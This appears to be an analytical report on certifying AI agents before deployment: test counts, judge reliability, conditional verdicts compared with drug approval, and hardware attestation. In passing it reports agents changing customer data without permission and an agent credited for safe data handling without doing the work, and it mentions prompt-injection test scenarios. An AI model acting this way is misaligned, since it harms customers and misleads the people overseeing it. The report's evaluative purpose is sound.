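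The pilot generated 1,800 scenarios with its main model but spread them over five combinations of industry and country, which leaves 360 for any one kind of agent. An agent that passed all 360 could still fail about 83 times a day.

Stronger claims require far more tests. The certifier would need about 30,000 clean tests to bring the limit down to one failure a day, and about 11 million to bring it down to one a year. Luong Tuan and Sanyal's proposed test software would run ten scenarios at a time, each with a default time limit of 60 seconds. If every scenario used its full minute, 30,000 would take about two days and 11 million about two years.

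All this holds only if the certifier draws the tests in the same proportions as real use, and Luong Tuan and Sanyal's scenarios are not drawn that way. Their generator writes cases for each regulation, adds extra cases just above and below limits such as $10,000, and includes deliberate attacks. Most of a bank's transactions are nothing like these, so an agent could fail 5 percent of a suite full of attacks and still handle ordinary payments almost perfectly.

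The mismatch can also inflate an agent's score. If only one scenario in 30 contains an accented name, an agent that mangles all such names could still score 97 percent and be approved.

A certifier could run two sets of tests. The first would use a random sample of the bank's past cases to estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary work. The second would use difficult cases and attacks to check for failures on the veto list. The certifier would report the two sets of results separately instead of combining them into one percentage.

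### What testing can't establish

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered systems such as aircraft controls, which might be allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They treated the software as a black box that fails with a fixed probability on each input, as in the calculations above. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure.

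Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten testing enough. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the share of inputs that caused failures fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend had continued to the level required for aircraft, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. After a system has run for some period without failing, an observer who knows nothing else about it should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. By that reasoning, if the bank's agent passes 1,800 tests without a failure, it has an even chance of making its first 1,800 decisions in operation without one. At 10,000 decisions a day, that is a little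 over four hours' work. The agent's chance of completing its first day without a failure is about 15 percent.

Other evidence, such as a simple design or a developer's good record, can justify more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that a good record adds less confidence than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance is 92 percent. The formula also holds only if the new product is like the old ones, which is hard to judge for software.

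They are also wary of repairs, since a fix can introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence in it is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. This seems especially important for an agent, because changing an instruction can affect its behaviour in many situations besides the one the developer meant to correct. If the developer edits the prompt after a failed scenario, the certifier shouldn't add new passes to the old ones as if they came from the same agent.

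Testing can still be useful to a bank despite these papers' findings. Butler and Finelli found that testers could establish very high reliability for a system that receives few inputs and runs much faster in tests than in use. A system that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second would take about 1.3 years to test. The bank's agent receives inputs more often than that, but a certifier can use simulation to run many cases in parallel. Compliance staff also aren't held to a billion-to-one standard.

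Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, but that measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every such case. He warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where they could have measured reliability.

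In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the testing software and the means of judging results then mattered more. These doubts apply directly to an LLM judge. If the judge errs once in 100 cases, a certifier can't use it alone to confirm that an agent fails only once in 10,000.

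The right standard also depends on how well the work is done without the agent. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot might reduce risk because human surgeons make mistakes too. Seventeen errors a day could be an improvement if the bank's staff now make 40 on the same work, but unacceptable if they make two. Neither certificate proposal bases its threshold on such a comparison.

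### The conditional verdict

Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options when the evidence is insufficient. An organisation can refuse to use the system, use it with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, or lower the requirement for the system's early use and admit that this is a social and political decision about acceptable risk. A conditional verdict can support the third option if its conditions limit the risk.

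Under the Trust Certificate, an agent that passes between 24 and 28 of 30 scenarios gets a conditional verdict and goes to a reviewer. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 has a 79 percent chance of a conditional verdict, and even one at 0.75, which should be rejected, has a 35 percent chance. Any agent with a true pass rate between roughly 0.79 and 0.94 is more likely than not to get a conditional verdict.

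The reviewer can see which scenarios the agent failed and why the judge failed it. Luong Tuan and Sanyal don't say what should persuade the reviewer to release the agent, and they don't require a written reason. They call the reviewer a "human operator", which suggests an employee of the organisation that wants to use the agent. If so, when an independent certifier's verdict is doubtful, an interested party decides whether to release the agent.

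Saparning wants the conditions attached to his middle verdict in a form that software can check. His three examples would differ a good deal in practice:

- **Extra logging.** Software can confirm that records arrive and that nobody has altered them. It can't easily tell whether the agent did something that never entered the log. Logging also prevents no harm by itself, though it helps investigators afterwards.
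- **A human veto.** Software can hold back each report until an employee approves it. It can't establish that the employee read the report.
- **Early reassessment.** Software can compare today's date with the deadline and stop the agent when the deadline passes. This is the easiest condition to enforce, although somebody still has to carry out a serious reassessment.

Saparning expects insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators to check the conditions automatically. He doesn't assign the duty to any one of them or explain how they would get access to the bank's systems. If the bank's own software reports that the veto is active, an insurer that checks the report is still relying on the bank. Each of the three may also assume that another is checking.

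The conditions also need to address the fault, since extra logging won't prevent another missed sanctions match. A certifier could list the failed tests beside each condition so buyers can judge whether it addresses the failure.

### Conditional approval of medicines

Since 2006, European regulators have used conditional marketing authorisations to let companies sell medicines before the full clinical data are available. According to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* (Maksimova, van Thiel and colleagues, 2024), regulators must find that the medicine's known benefits outweigh its risks, that it meets an unmet need, that the company is likely to supply the missing data, and that the benefit of having the medicine now outweighs the risk of using it while that data is missing.

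The company must then complete further studies, known as specific obligations, which are legally binding. It reports on them every year, and regulators decide whether to renew the authorisation for another year. Once the studies are complete, the medicine can move to a standard authorisation.

Companies have often finished the work late. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* checked obligations on cancer medicines in December 2018. Companies had met all the clinical obligations for half of the European approvals that had them, but on time for only one approved use. The other half still had open obligations, all behind schedule. The median delay was ten months and the longest was five years. The sample includes ordinary approvals, which had a median delay of 29 months, compared with six months for conditional ones. The yearly renewal may be one reason for the difference,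 though the numbers are small. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine* cites an earlier finding of delays or discrepancies in more than a third of Europe's conditional approvals.

Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed 26 cancer medicines until the end of March 2025. Ten had moved to a standard authorisation, two had left the market and 14 remained conditional. According to their list of dates, the final deadline had passed for 14 of the 26 medicines. Regulators had settled the status of four of these by the deadline and six after it, while the other four were still conditional. One breast cancer medicine was three years past its deadline. Some of this delay may come from regulators, who need time to review a study after the company delivers it.

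Medicines don't usually stay conditionally approved forever. *The Role of Regulator-Imposed Post-Approval Studies in Health Technology Assessments* examined an earlier group of 36 medicines, and 53 percent of those approved from 2006 onwards had a standard authorisation by the end of 2018. But some cases take many years. Maksimova and colleagues mention a thyroid cancer medicine whose permitted use regulators restricted after 11 years.

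### From exception to usual route

The history of drug approval also shows how a conditional route can become routine. By the end of 2023, the EU had granted 89 conditional authorisations, almost half of them in the previous four years, including seven for Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. Maksimova and colleagues report that cancer drug companies once used the route to rescue applications with weak data but later began to plan for it. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues found that companies had requested conditional approval from the start for 18 of the 26 medicines in their study. In 2021, ten of the 27 new cancer medicines came through this route. Among all medicines approved from 2017 to 2022, the share was only 9 percent, so the shift was largely confined to fields where companies could argue that the need was urgent.

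Maksimova and colleagues warn of "benefit slippage", in which strict criteria gradually loosen because each new case resembles one already accepted. This could happen at the bank, where a reviewer may find it hard to refuse an agent that passed 26 of 30 scenarios after releasing one that passed 27. A developer would soon notice that 24 passes are enough to reach a sympathetic reviewer, and that improving the agent to reach 29 takes much more work.

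People also come to depend on a product while its status is still provisional. Spain began paying for 22 of the 26 cancer medicines after a median wait of 2.4 years, while regulators took 4.5 years to settle a medicine's status. The Japanese comparison describes a US case in which appeals from patients and doctors made it hard to withdraw a medicine of doubtful value. A bank that has reassigned its investigators would have similar reasons to resist switching off a conditionally certified agent.

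Japan can grant regenerative medicines, such as cell therapies, a time-limited approval that lapses automatically if the company doesn't obtain a standard one. A deployment gate could easily apply the same rule to agents. The bank would need staff ready to take over the agent's work on the expiry date, or the pressure to extend the approval would be hard to resist.

The precedent is also weaker because a conditional verdict on an agent can mean two different things. European regulators grant conditional approval when evidence is missing, and they require the applicant to produce it. An agent's conditional verdict can also mean that evidence is missing, or it can mean that the agent has a known fault. A result of 27 out of 30 may come from a good agent that was unlucky or from a mediocre one. Resolving that kind of doubt about a medicine can take years of patient trials, but a certifier can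 run another 300 scenarios on an agent. Running them in parallel on Luong Tuan and Sanyal's proposed software would take half an hour if each took its full minute. It would make sense to do that before sending the case to a reviewer, and to keep the conditional verdict for agents with a known fault that a specific restriction can contain.

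## Do automatically generated tests cover the rules and find the faults?

Running more scenarios helps only if they test the right things. Luong Tuan and Sanyal want software to write the scenarios from an ontology, the structured description of an industry that also supplies the operational envelope. In their June 2026 pilot, tests generated this way covered about half the legal requirements on a checklist and caught two in five of the planted faults.

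### From a rule to a test

*Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, describes the ontology's three layers. The role layer records how people in a given job make decisions, which figures they watch and what they may approve. The domain layer holds the industry's terms, regulations and performance measures, with a healthy range for each measure. The interaction layer records who hands work to whom, whose approval a decision needs and where a case goes when it exceeds someone's authority.

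The generator works through the ontology and the agent's permissions:

1. For each regulation, write at least one positive case, in which the agent should apply the rule, and one negative case, in which it should detect and reject a violation. If the rule contains a number, add cases just above and just below it.
2. For each performance measure, write questions that make the agent calculate or interpret it.
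3. For each permitted action, write attacks, such as injected instructions or attempts to talk the agent out of a compliance check.
4. Remove duplicates.

For the rule on large cash transactions, a positive case might be a $14,000 cash deposit that the agent should report. In a negative case, a customer might ask to have the same deposit recorded as two smaller ones. The boundary cases might be deposits of $9,999 and $10,001. The US rule applies only above $10,000, but an agent that wrongly reports deposits of exactly $10,000 would pass all four cases. The generator should therefore also test a deposit of exactly $10,000.

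No step in the procedure draws on the interaction layer. This is an odd gap, because the bank's agent should escalate when it is unsure. Some attacks may involve escalation, since "escalate" is one of the agent's permitted actions, but the procedure doesn't require testing an ordinary case that the agent should hand over.

The ontology also supplies the agent's background knowledge and the judge's standard for a correct answer. Luong Tuan and Sanyal see this as an advantage, since a better ontology improves both the agent and the tests. An error in the ontology would also affect both. If it wrongly put the limit for cash reports at $100,000, the agent would apply that limit, the generator would write tests around it, and the judge would mark the agent's answers correct.

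Luong Tuan and Sanyal's platform doesn't yet use the full procedure, which they plan to add later. For now, it generates tests from templates, and people curate the results by hand.

### Four ways to write a test suite

The pilot compared the ontology with three simpler methods of generating tests. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, wrote suites of 30 scenarios for five combinations of industry and country: financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. It wrote three suites per method for each combination, 60 in all.

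| Method | What the model received | Legal requirements covered | Planted faults that some test should catch | Planted faults caught in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The agent's role and industry | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| Persona | The same, plus five personas and six kinds of scenario | 33% | 57% | 53% |
| Retrieval | Role and industry, plus eight text passages from the ontology | 45% | 64% | 57% |
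| Ontology | Role and industry, plus the structured ontology with 30% of its regulations withheld | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Luong Tuan and Sanyal drew up a checklist of 125 requirements from statutes and other primary sources, 25 per combination. A requirement counted as covered if at least one scenario tested it. They also planted 25 faults, five per combination, in the agents' instructions. In one, a Vietnamese insurance agent used a solvency margin of 80 percent instead of the correct 100.

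The ontology's lead over the persona method, 48.3 against 33.1 percent, was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). Its leads over plain prompting (p = 0.24) and retrieval (p = 1.0) were not. These p-values include a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of comparisons. The lead over the persona method has some practical interest because that method imitates a commercial simulator from Lyzr, but the persona method covered less than a plain prompt did.

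The ontology's whole lead over retrieval comes from healthcare, where the ontology covered 59 percent of the requirements and retrieval covered 36 percent. Across the other four combinations, retrieval covered slightly more on average. In US financial technology, the field of the bank's agent, plain prompting covered 40 percent and the ontology covered 39 percent.

The ontology's structure may therefore matter less than its content. Tuan and Sanyal's companion paper also suggests this. On its main model, agents given plain passages averaged 0.83 across four measures of quality, and agents given the structured ontology averaged 0.77, though no single measure differed significantly. A bank might get much of the benefit by pasting the relevant regulations into a prompt.

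The ontology's scenarios scored highest for industry detail, at 4.77 out of 5, against 4.53 to 4.62 for the other methods. The differences were statistically significant, but Luong Tuan and Sanyal had decided in advance that only a difference of a full point would matter in practice.

### Why more tests may not reach 95 percent

Under the framework's rules, a certificate requires tests for at least 95 percent of the applicable regulations. On a 25-item checklist that means 24 requirements, and the average ontology suite covered 12. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 95 percent rule counts regulations in the ontology, while the pilot counted requirements in the law. The pilot's measure is better, because a certifier could satisfy the rule with an ontology that leaves out half the law.

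Small suites explain part of the shortfall. Testing 25 requirements twice each would take 50 scenarios, unless some scenarios tested several requirements. Luong Tuan and Sanyal also withheld 30 percent of the ontology's regulations from the model, to check that it wasn't just repeating its source. If the ontology matched the checklist item for item and the suites covered none of the withheld items, the suites still covered only about 69 percent of the items the model was given.

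The results for Vietnamese banking suggest that larger suites alone wouldn't be enough. A single ontology suite covered about 12 of the 25 requirements on average, and three together, with 90 scenarios, covered only 14. Three retrieval suites covered 15. An anti-money-laundering agent needs tests of cash reporting, detection of split transactions, and customer identity checks, but the ontology suites tested only the first two and the retrieval suites only the third.

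Pooling all six suites would bring coverage to 18 of 25, or 72 percent, so mixing methods seems to help more than repeating one. A certifier could also ask for a test of each requirement the suites still miss, but would need a checklist compiled independently of the ontology.

### Two planted faults in five

A test can cover a rule without exposing an agent that breaks it. For each fault, Luong Tuan and Sanyal checked whether the suite contained a scenario that should reveal it, then whether running the faulty agent on that scenario did reveal it. The ontology suites caught an average of two of the five faults per combination, the fewest of the four methods, while retrieval caught nearly three. With so few faults, the ranking could be due to chance. They report no significant differences in fault detection, though their published statistical test (p = 0.89) applies only to whether a suitable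 scenario existed.

They repeated the experiment with two other models writing the tests, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B. With both, the ontology method had higher coverage than the persona method. But Claude's ontology suites, which had the highest coverage of the three models, caught the fewest faults. Qwen's covered only 30 percent of the requirements and caught 56 percent of the faults. Three models are too few to establish a trade-off between coverage and fault detection, but these results don't justify using one as a substitute for the other.

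In Qwen's results, only 40 percent of the faults had a scenario that should have revealed them, yet the runs revealed 56 percent. That is impossible if Luong Tuan and Sanyal ran only those scenarios, as their description implies. They attribute the difference to an interaction between the ontology and the model. It is also possible that the LLM judge, which decided both whether a scenario should reveal a fault and whether it did, was wrong about many of the scenarios.

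The planted faults were wrong thresholds, missing regulations, breaches of the agent's role, vulnerabilities to attack and miscalculated measures. The Vietnamese bank's faulty name conversion fits none of these types, so the pilot provides no evidence that generated tests would find such a fault.

It also doesn't show how safe a certified agent would be, because Luong Tuan and Sanyal describe running only agents with planted faults. Unsurprisingly, none of these agents reached the threshold for approval. Without runs on good agents, nobody can tell how often the tests would fail one.

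The Vietnamese case already left it unclear whether the gate exists. Luong Tuan and Sanyal add to the doubt when they write in their conclusion that the framework "already produces" signed certificates and records from the gate.

### One model and one author on both sides

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the main set of tests and graded all of them. Models can rate their own output too highly, a tendency called self-enhancement bias. Claude's ontology suites received the highest marks of the three models for coverage and industry detail, but the pilot can't show whether this was due to bias or better tests. The comparison between the four methods is less vulnerable to this bias, because each model wrote suites using all of them.

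Luong Tuan and Sanyal reply that the lead over the persona method held when other models wrote the tests. They also ran the judge at temperature zero, which removes most random variation, and gave it narrow yes-or-no questions for most of the grading. They used ordinary code for some threshold checks. They accept that these steps only partly solve the problem, and plan to have a model from another company grade a sample.

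They also state that an earlier pilot validated their judge, but that pilot, reported in the companion paper, compared ways of giving agents information. It used the same judge and took its correct answers from the same ontology. Tuan and Sanyal concede there that they can't fully rule out distortions by the judge without human validation, so the judge's accuracy remains untested.

The checklist has a similar weakness. The same person designed it and the ontology, so that person's view of which rules matter could have shaped both the tests and the marking. Luong Tuan and Sanyal point to the statutes behind the checklist and to the withheld regulations, but they call the withheld regulations a "pseudo-control" and want outside regulatory experts to review a sample.

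Luong Tuan founded and owns the company behind the platform, and so had a motive to report that the ontology found more faults than a plain prompt. The paper reports that it didn't, and unfavourable results like this are the most credible part of the pilot because they go against the owner's interest. The conflict-of-interest statement says that the ownership had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and that the paper reports every result in full, including the non-significant ones.

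### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Setting an LLM judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts consistent, but they can still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents for an airline and a retailer could change customers' records. An LLM judge that read each conversation twice gave the same verdict on 98.2 percent of them. The judge agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2 percent.

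Im's counts imply that the judge passed about 96 percent of the conversations and the benchmark passed about 53 percent. Under the Trust Certificate's thresholds, a pass rate of 96 percent means approval and 53 percent means rejection.

Human reviewers examined 120 of the conversations and found 11 in which the agent had changed data without permission, for example by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. The judge passed at least ten of the 11, even when given the policy document or the full transcript. The strongest model Im tried as a judge still passed six. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

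A simple program also caught all 11. It checked whether the log showed a change to the data and compared that with whether the task called for one.

Eleven cases is a small sample, and Im's main judge, the small model GPT-4.1 mini, had no criteria written for each task. Luong Tuan and Sanyal's judge would have such criteria. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Im and a colleague labelled the 120 conversations separately, and even after meeting to settle the criteria, they agreed on policy compliance in only 74 percent of the conversations. Their kappa was 0.31, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

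### Narrow questions get better answers

Other studies are more favourable to automated judges. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a judge given safety criteria for each case matched the consensus of two human reviewers on 96 percent of runs by computer-using agents. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a judge reached kappas of 0.72 and 0.82 against human experts, though on only 25 cases for each of two models. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety labels on 90 percent of 300 conversations, but the study tested everyday exchanges with text and images rather than business agents.

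*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) is closer to the Trust Certificate because software also generates its scenarios. Its GPT-5.4 judge agreed with individual reviewers 78 percent of the time, and the reviewers agreed with each other 80 percent of the time. On runs where the reviewers agreed, the judge gave the same answer 85 percent of the time.

A judge's reliability depends largely on what it is asked to check. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed strongly with people on specific checks of coding agents, such as file reading and resource use. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which meant tracking everything it did through a long log. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found judges more reliable on detailed factual criteria than on matters of interpretation. In one test, an agent asked to summarise a set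 of software issues and remove sensitive data never opened the issues, but the judge still credited it with handling the data safely. Judged the same way, the bank's agent could pass a test for improper disclosure by doing no work.

Judgements about regulated advice seem especially unreliable. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge answers that mostly concerned regulated fields such as finance or automated decisions about people. The judges agreed on whether an answer was safe 74 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the language. Chance alone can produce agreement this high, since two judges who each call 90 percent of answers safe at random would agree 82 percent of the time. After correcting for chance, agreement was slightly below zero. It was much higher for answers about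 violence and other obvious harms.

One of the six judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the regulated-field answers unsafe, so the choice of judge could decide an agent's verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read a sample of another judge's decisions and found that it was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting omissions. They studied written answers rather than actions, but the same weakness would be serious when judging an anti-money-laundering agent, because failing to file a report is among the worst errors such an agent can make.

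A judge's explanation can also mislead. In preliminary work for *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave scores that didn't match its written reasoning when judging a test of harmful agent behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 didn't show this problem. A person reviewing a conditional verdict should therefore check what the agent did as well as read the judge's reasons.

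### Correcting the judge's errors

Some judges are too strict. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, Claude Sonnet 3.5 caught 175 of 177 unsafe responses but also flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. With that judge, a flawless agent would score about 83 percent and receive a conditional verdict.

A certifier can measure such errors by having people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, both passes and failures. Let a be the share of bad runs that the judge passes and b the share of good runs that it fails. An agent with a true pass rate p then gets an observed rate q:

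q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the strict judge, a is about 0.01 and b about 0.17, so the divisor is 0.82 and the correction works well. For Im's main judge, measured against the benchmark's scoring, a is about 0.92 and b about 0.015. The divisor is about 0.06, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes about 16 points in the corrected rate.

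A strict judge is therefore much easier to work with, because people can recheck the runs it failed, which are usually a minority. With a lenient judge, they would have to recheck the passes. The error rates apply only to the kinds of agent and scenario in the sample, so a certifier would need new samples for other kinds. Luong Tuan and Sanyal report neither rate for their judge.

A certifier can also use ordinary code instead of the judge to check for missing reports and forbidden actions. The judge then assesses only what the agent writes. People should review a large share of those verdicts, because one false pass could hide a failure that ought to block approval.

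## What does a machine-verifiable attestation prove?

Cryptographic checks can show whether anyone has altered the certificate and whether the bank is running the code that the certifier tested, but not whether the test result is correct. If a lenient judge inflates the pass rate of the bank's agent, the certificate will carry the inflated figure and still pass every check.

### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and logs

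Luong Tuan and Sanyal define a Trust Certificate with six parts: the operational envelope, the test scenarios, the results, the verdict, a timestamp and a signature. The signature must tie the certificate to a hash of the agent's code, a model version and an ontology version, so that changing any of them invalidates the certificate.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and with a sound function nobody has a practical way to find two files that share one. The bank can hash the code on its own servers and compare the result with the hash in the certificate. If they match, the bank has the code the certificate refers to. They won't match if someone has changed the cash-reporting limit in the code from $10,000 to $100,000, or if someone has only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, so a mismatch shows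 that the code changed but not whether the change matters.

A matching hash verifies only the data that was hashed. Luong Tuan and Sanyal's list doesn't include the agent's prompt or its tool settings. If the developers keep these in the same files as the code, the code hash covers them. But if the software stores the prompt in a database, an administrator can edit it on a web page and change the agent's behavior without changing the code hash. A certifier should therefore hash the prompt, the tool definitions and the permissions as well.

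The certifier signs the certificate with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The bank learns from this check that somebody with the private key signed exactly this document, but not whether the certifier ran the tests or whether the results are right. The bank also needs a reliable way to find out whose key it is, since the certificate's six parts don't include the certifier's name.

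The certifier fills in the timestamp itself, so a dishonest certifier could backdate it. An independent timestamping service prevents this by signing the certificate's hash together with the current time. Suppose the agent misses a sanctions match on 3 March, and the bank later produces a certificate dated 1 March. An independent timestamp would show whether the certificate existed before the failure, but not when the tests took place, which might have been a year earlier.

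A public log is a list that anyone can read and that its operator may add to but not change. The operator commonly hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole list. If the operator alters an old entry, that final hash is no longer consistent with the ones that readers saved earlier. In a log of a million certificates, the bank needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that its certificate is included. The log is most useful if buyers refuse any certificate that isn't in it, because the certifier then can't quietly replace an embarrassing one.

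An append-only log protects its entries from later tampering, but if the software never records an action, nothing in the log will look wrong. Luong Tuan and Sanyal want to monitor live agents through such a log, kept by their platform, but append-only storage alone doesn't justify their claim that this gives the monitor a complete and trustworthy record. Test results can be left out too. A developer whose agent passed on the fifth attempt could log only that attempt. The certifier could prevent this by registering every test in the log before running it, so that readers would notice a missing result.

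### Remote attestation, step by step

So far, everything depends on the certifier honestly reporting what it ran. Hardware can reduce that dependence. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement of which code and data it loaded, so a chip signs the statement instead of a person or an organisation.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how this works on AMD's server chips, which protect a whole virtual machine. The hypervisor, the software that runs many customers' virtual machines on one computer, can normally read and change everything inside them. These chips encrypt each machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Someone elsewhere can then check what the machine is running:

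1. A security processor inside the chip hashes the initial contents of the virtual machine. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The security processor puts the measurement into a report and signs it with a key derived from fuses that the manufacturer set in the chip. The software in the virtual machine can add data of its own, such as an encryption key or the hash of a file.
3. The checker verifies the signature against AMD's chain of certificates, which shows that the report came from a genuine AMD chip.
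4. The checker compares the measurement with the one it expects for the approved software, and goes ahead only if they match.

The last step is useful only if someone has examined the approved software. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the software contains a backdoor, the chip will still sign an accurate measurement of the software, and the checker can't detect the backdoor from the report. An agent with the Vietnamese bank's faulty name conversion would also pass remote attestation.

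The measurement also covers only the initial contents. If the software loads a language model later, the software itself has to hash the model and add the hash to a report. The chip also cannot confirm that information from outside is correct. When the bank's agent looks up a name in a sanctions database on another server, attestation covers the code that sends the query but not the answer that comes back.

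### Testing a model that the auditor can't see

When an auditor wants to test a private model, the developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the auditor doesn't want to hand over test questions that the developer could train on. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides encrypt their material and send it to a trusted execution environment, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls an enclave. The design has three protocols.

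The first, called Prepare, is optional. The developer sends the full model to an enclave, which makes a quantised copy (one that stores each weight with fewer bits). The enclave then publishes an attestation that links the copy's hash to the original's. The auditor can then test the smaller copy when the full model doesn't fit.

In the audit protocol, a new enclave starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key and publishes an attestation of both. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then the developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the rest of the software, and produces a single overall result. It then publishes to a public log an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data.

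The inference protocol extends this to everyday use. An enclave fetches the earlier attestations from the log and loads the developer's model, but stops if the model's hash doesn't match the attestations. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back a reply with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. A user who receives a harmful reply can take that attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

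With this system, the bank would no longer have to take the certifier's word that this model achieved this score on this test. Schnabl and colleagues point out that it would also catch honest mistakes, such as mixing up two sets of results or releasing the wrong version.

### What a genuine audit attestation can hide

Suppose the auditor's test code ignores the model and prints "0.97". The enclave would run it and publish a genuine attestation for a score of 97 percent. A reader of the test code would notice at once, but Schnabl and colleagues keep the code and data confidential so that developers can't prepare for the test. The auditor shares them with a regulator, and the public sees only their hashes. The bank therefore relies on the regulator to have read the test and judged it relevant. An auditor could reduce this reliance by publishing tests when it retires them, so that anyone could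 check them against the hashes in the log.

If a test reports only one result, an average can again hide an unacceptable failure. The auditor could write test code that also counts failures on a veto list, and the enclave would attest to those counts just as easily.

The Prepare protocol's attestation proves that the enclave made the copy from the original, but not that the two behave alike. A bank that uses the full model based on a test of the copy is therefore using an untested model. In Schnabl and colleagues' results, the quantised model answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the same model at higher precision, partly because the two versions could take in different amounts of text. Their shares of toxic answers were much closer, at 2.4 and 2.6 percent.

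Whoever controls the host machine could also discard an unfavourable result before it reached the log, because the enclave depends on the host to send anything out. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block communication from their analysis. The attestation at the start of each audit doesn't identify the model, so outsiders couldn't tell whose result was missing. They could if the model's hash were added to a public entry before the test began.

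### The prototype and its costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves that ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, in a 4-bit version to save memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversation. The benchmarks tested a model's answers to prompts, so the prototype provides no evidence about agents that use tools. None of the benchmarks needed an LLM judge. An auditor who used one would have to run it inside an enclave too, or accept that the result depends on an outside service.

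| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics processor (GPU), no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it cost more than twice as much as running without one because it needed a larger machine. It costs about 48 times as much as a GPU, and most of that gap comes from doing the work without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but their table shows that ratio for four cores without an enclave.

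The price would matter less to the bank than the speed. Suppose the certifier runs 1,800 scenarios of 1,000 tokens each (an invented length). One enclave would take about 11 days and cost $104, while the GPU would take two and a half hours and cost about $2. The certifier could save time by running several enclaves at once. Memory is a harder limit. The bank would probably want a much larger model than this one, and Schnabl and colleagues found that larger models are difficult to host in enclaves.

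### Confidential computing on GPUs

Newer hardware has eased both problems. Some Nvidia GPUs can now work with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected this could cut the overhead of a finished system to about five times the cost of ordinary inference, and later measurements of inference found much lower overhead.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran language models on Nvidia's B200 with confidential computing switched on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 percent of its throughput, while standard software with its usual settings lost 30 to 40 percent. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so the lower figure deserves some caution.

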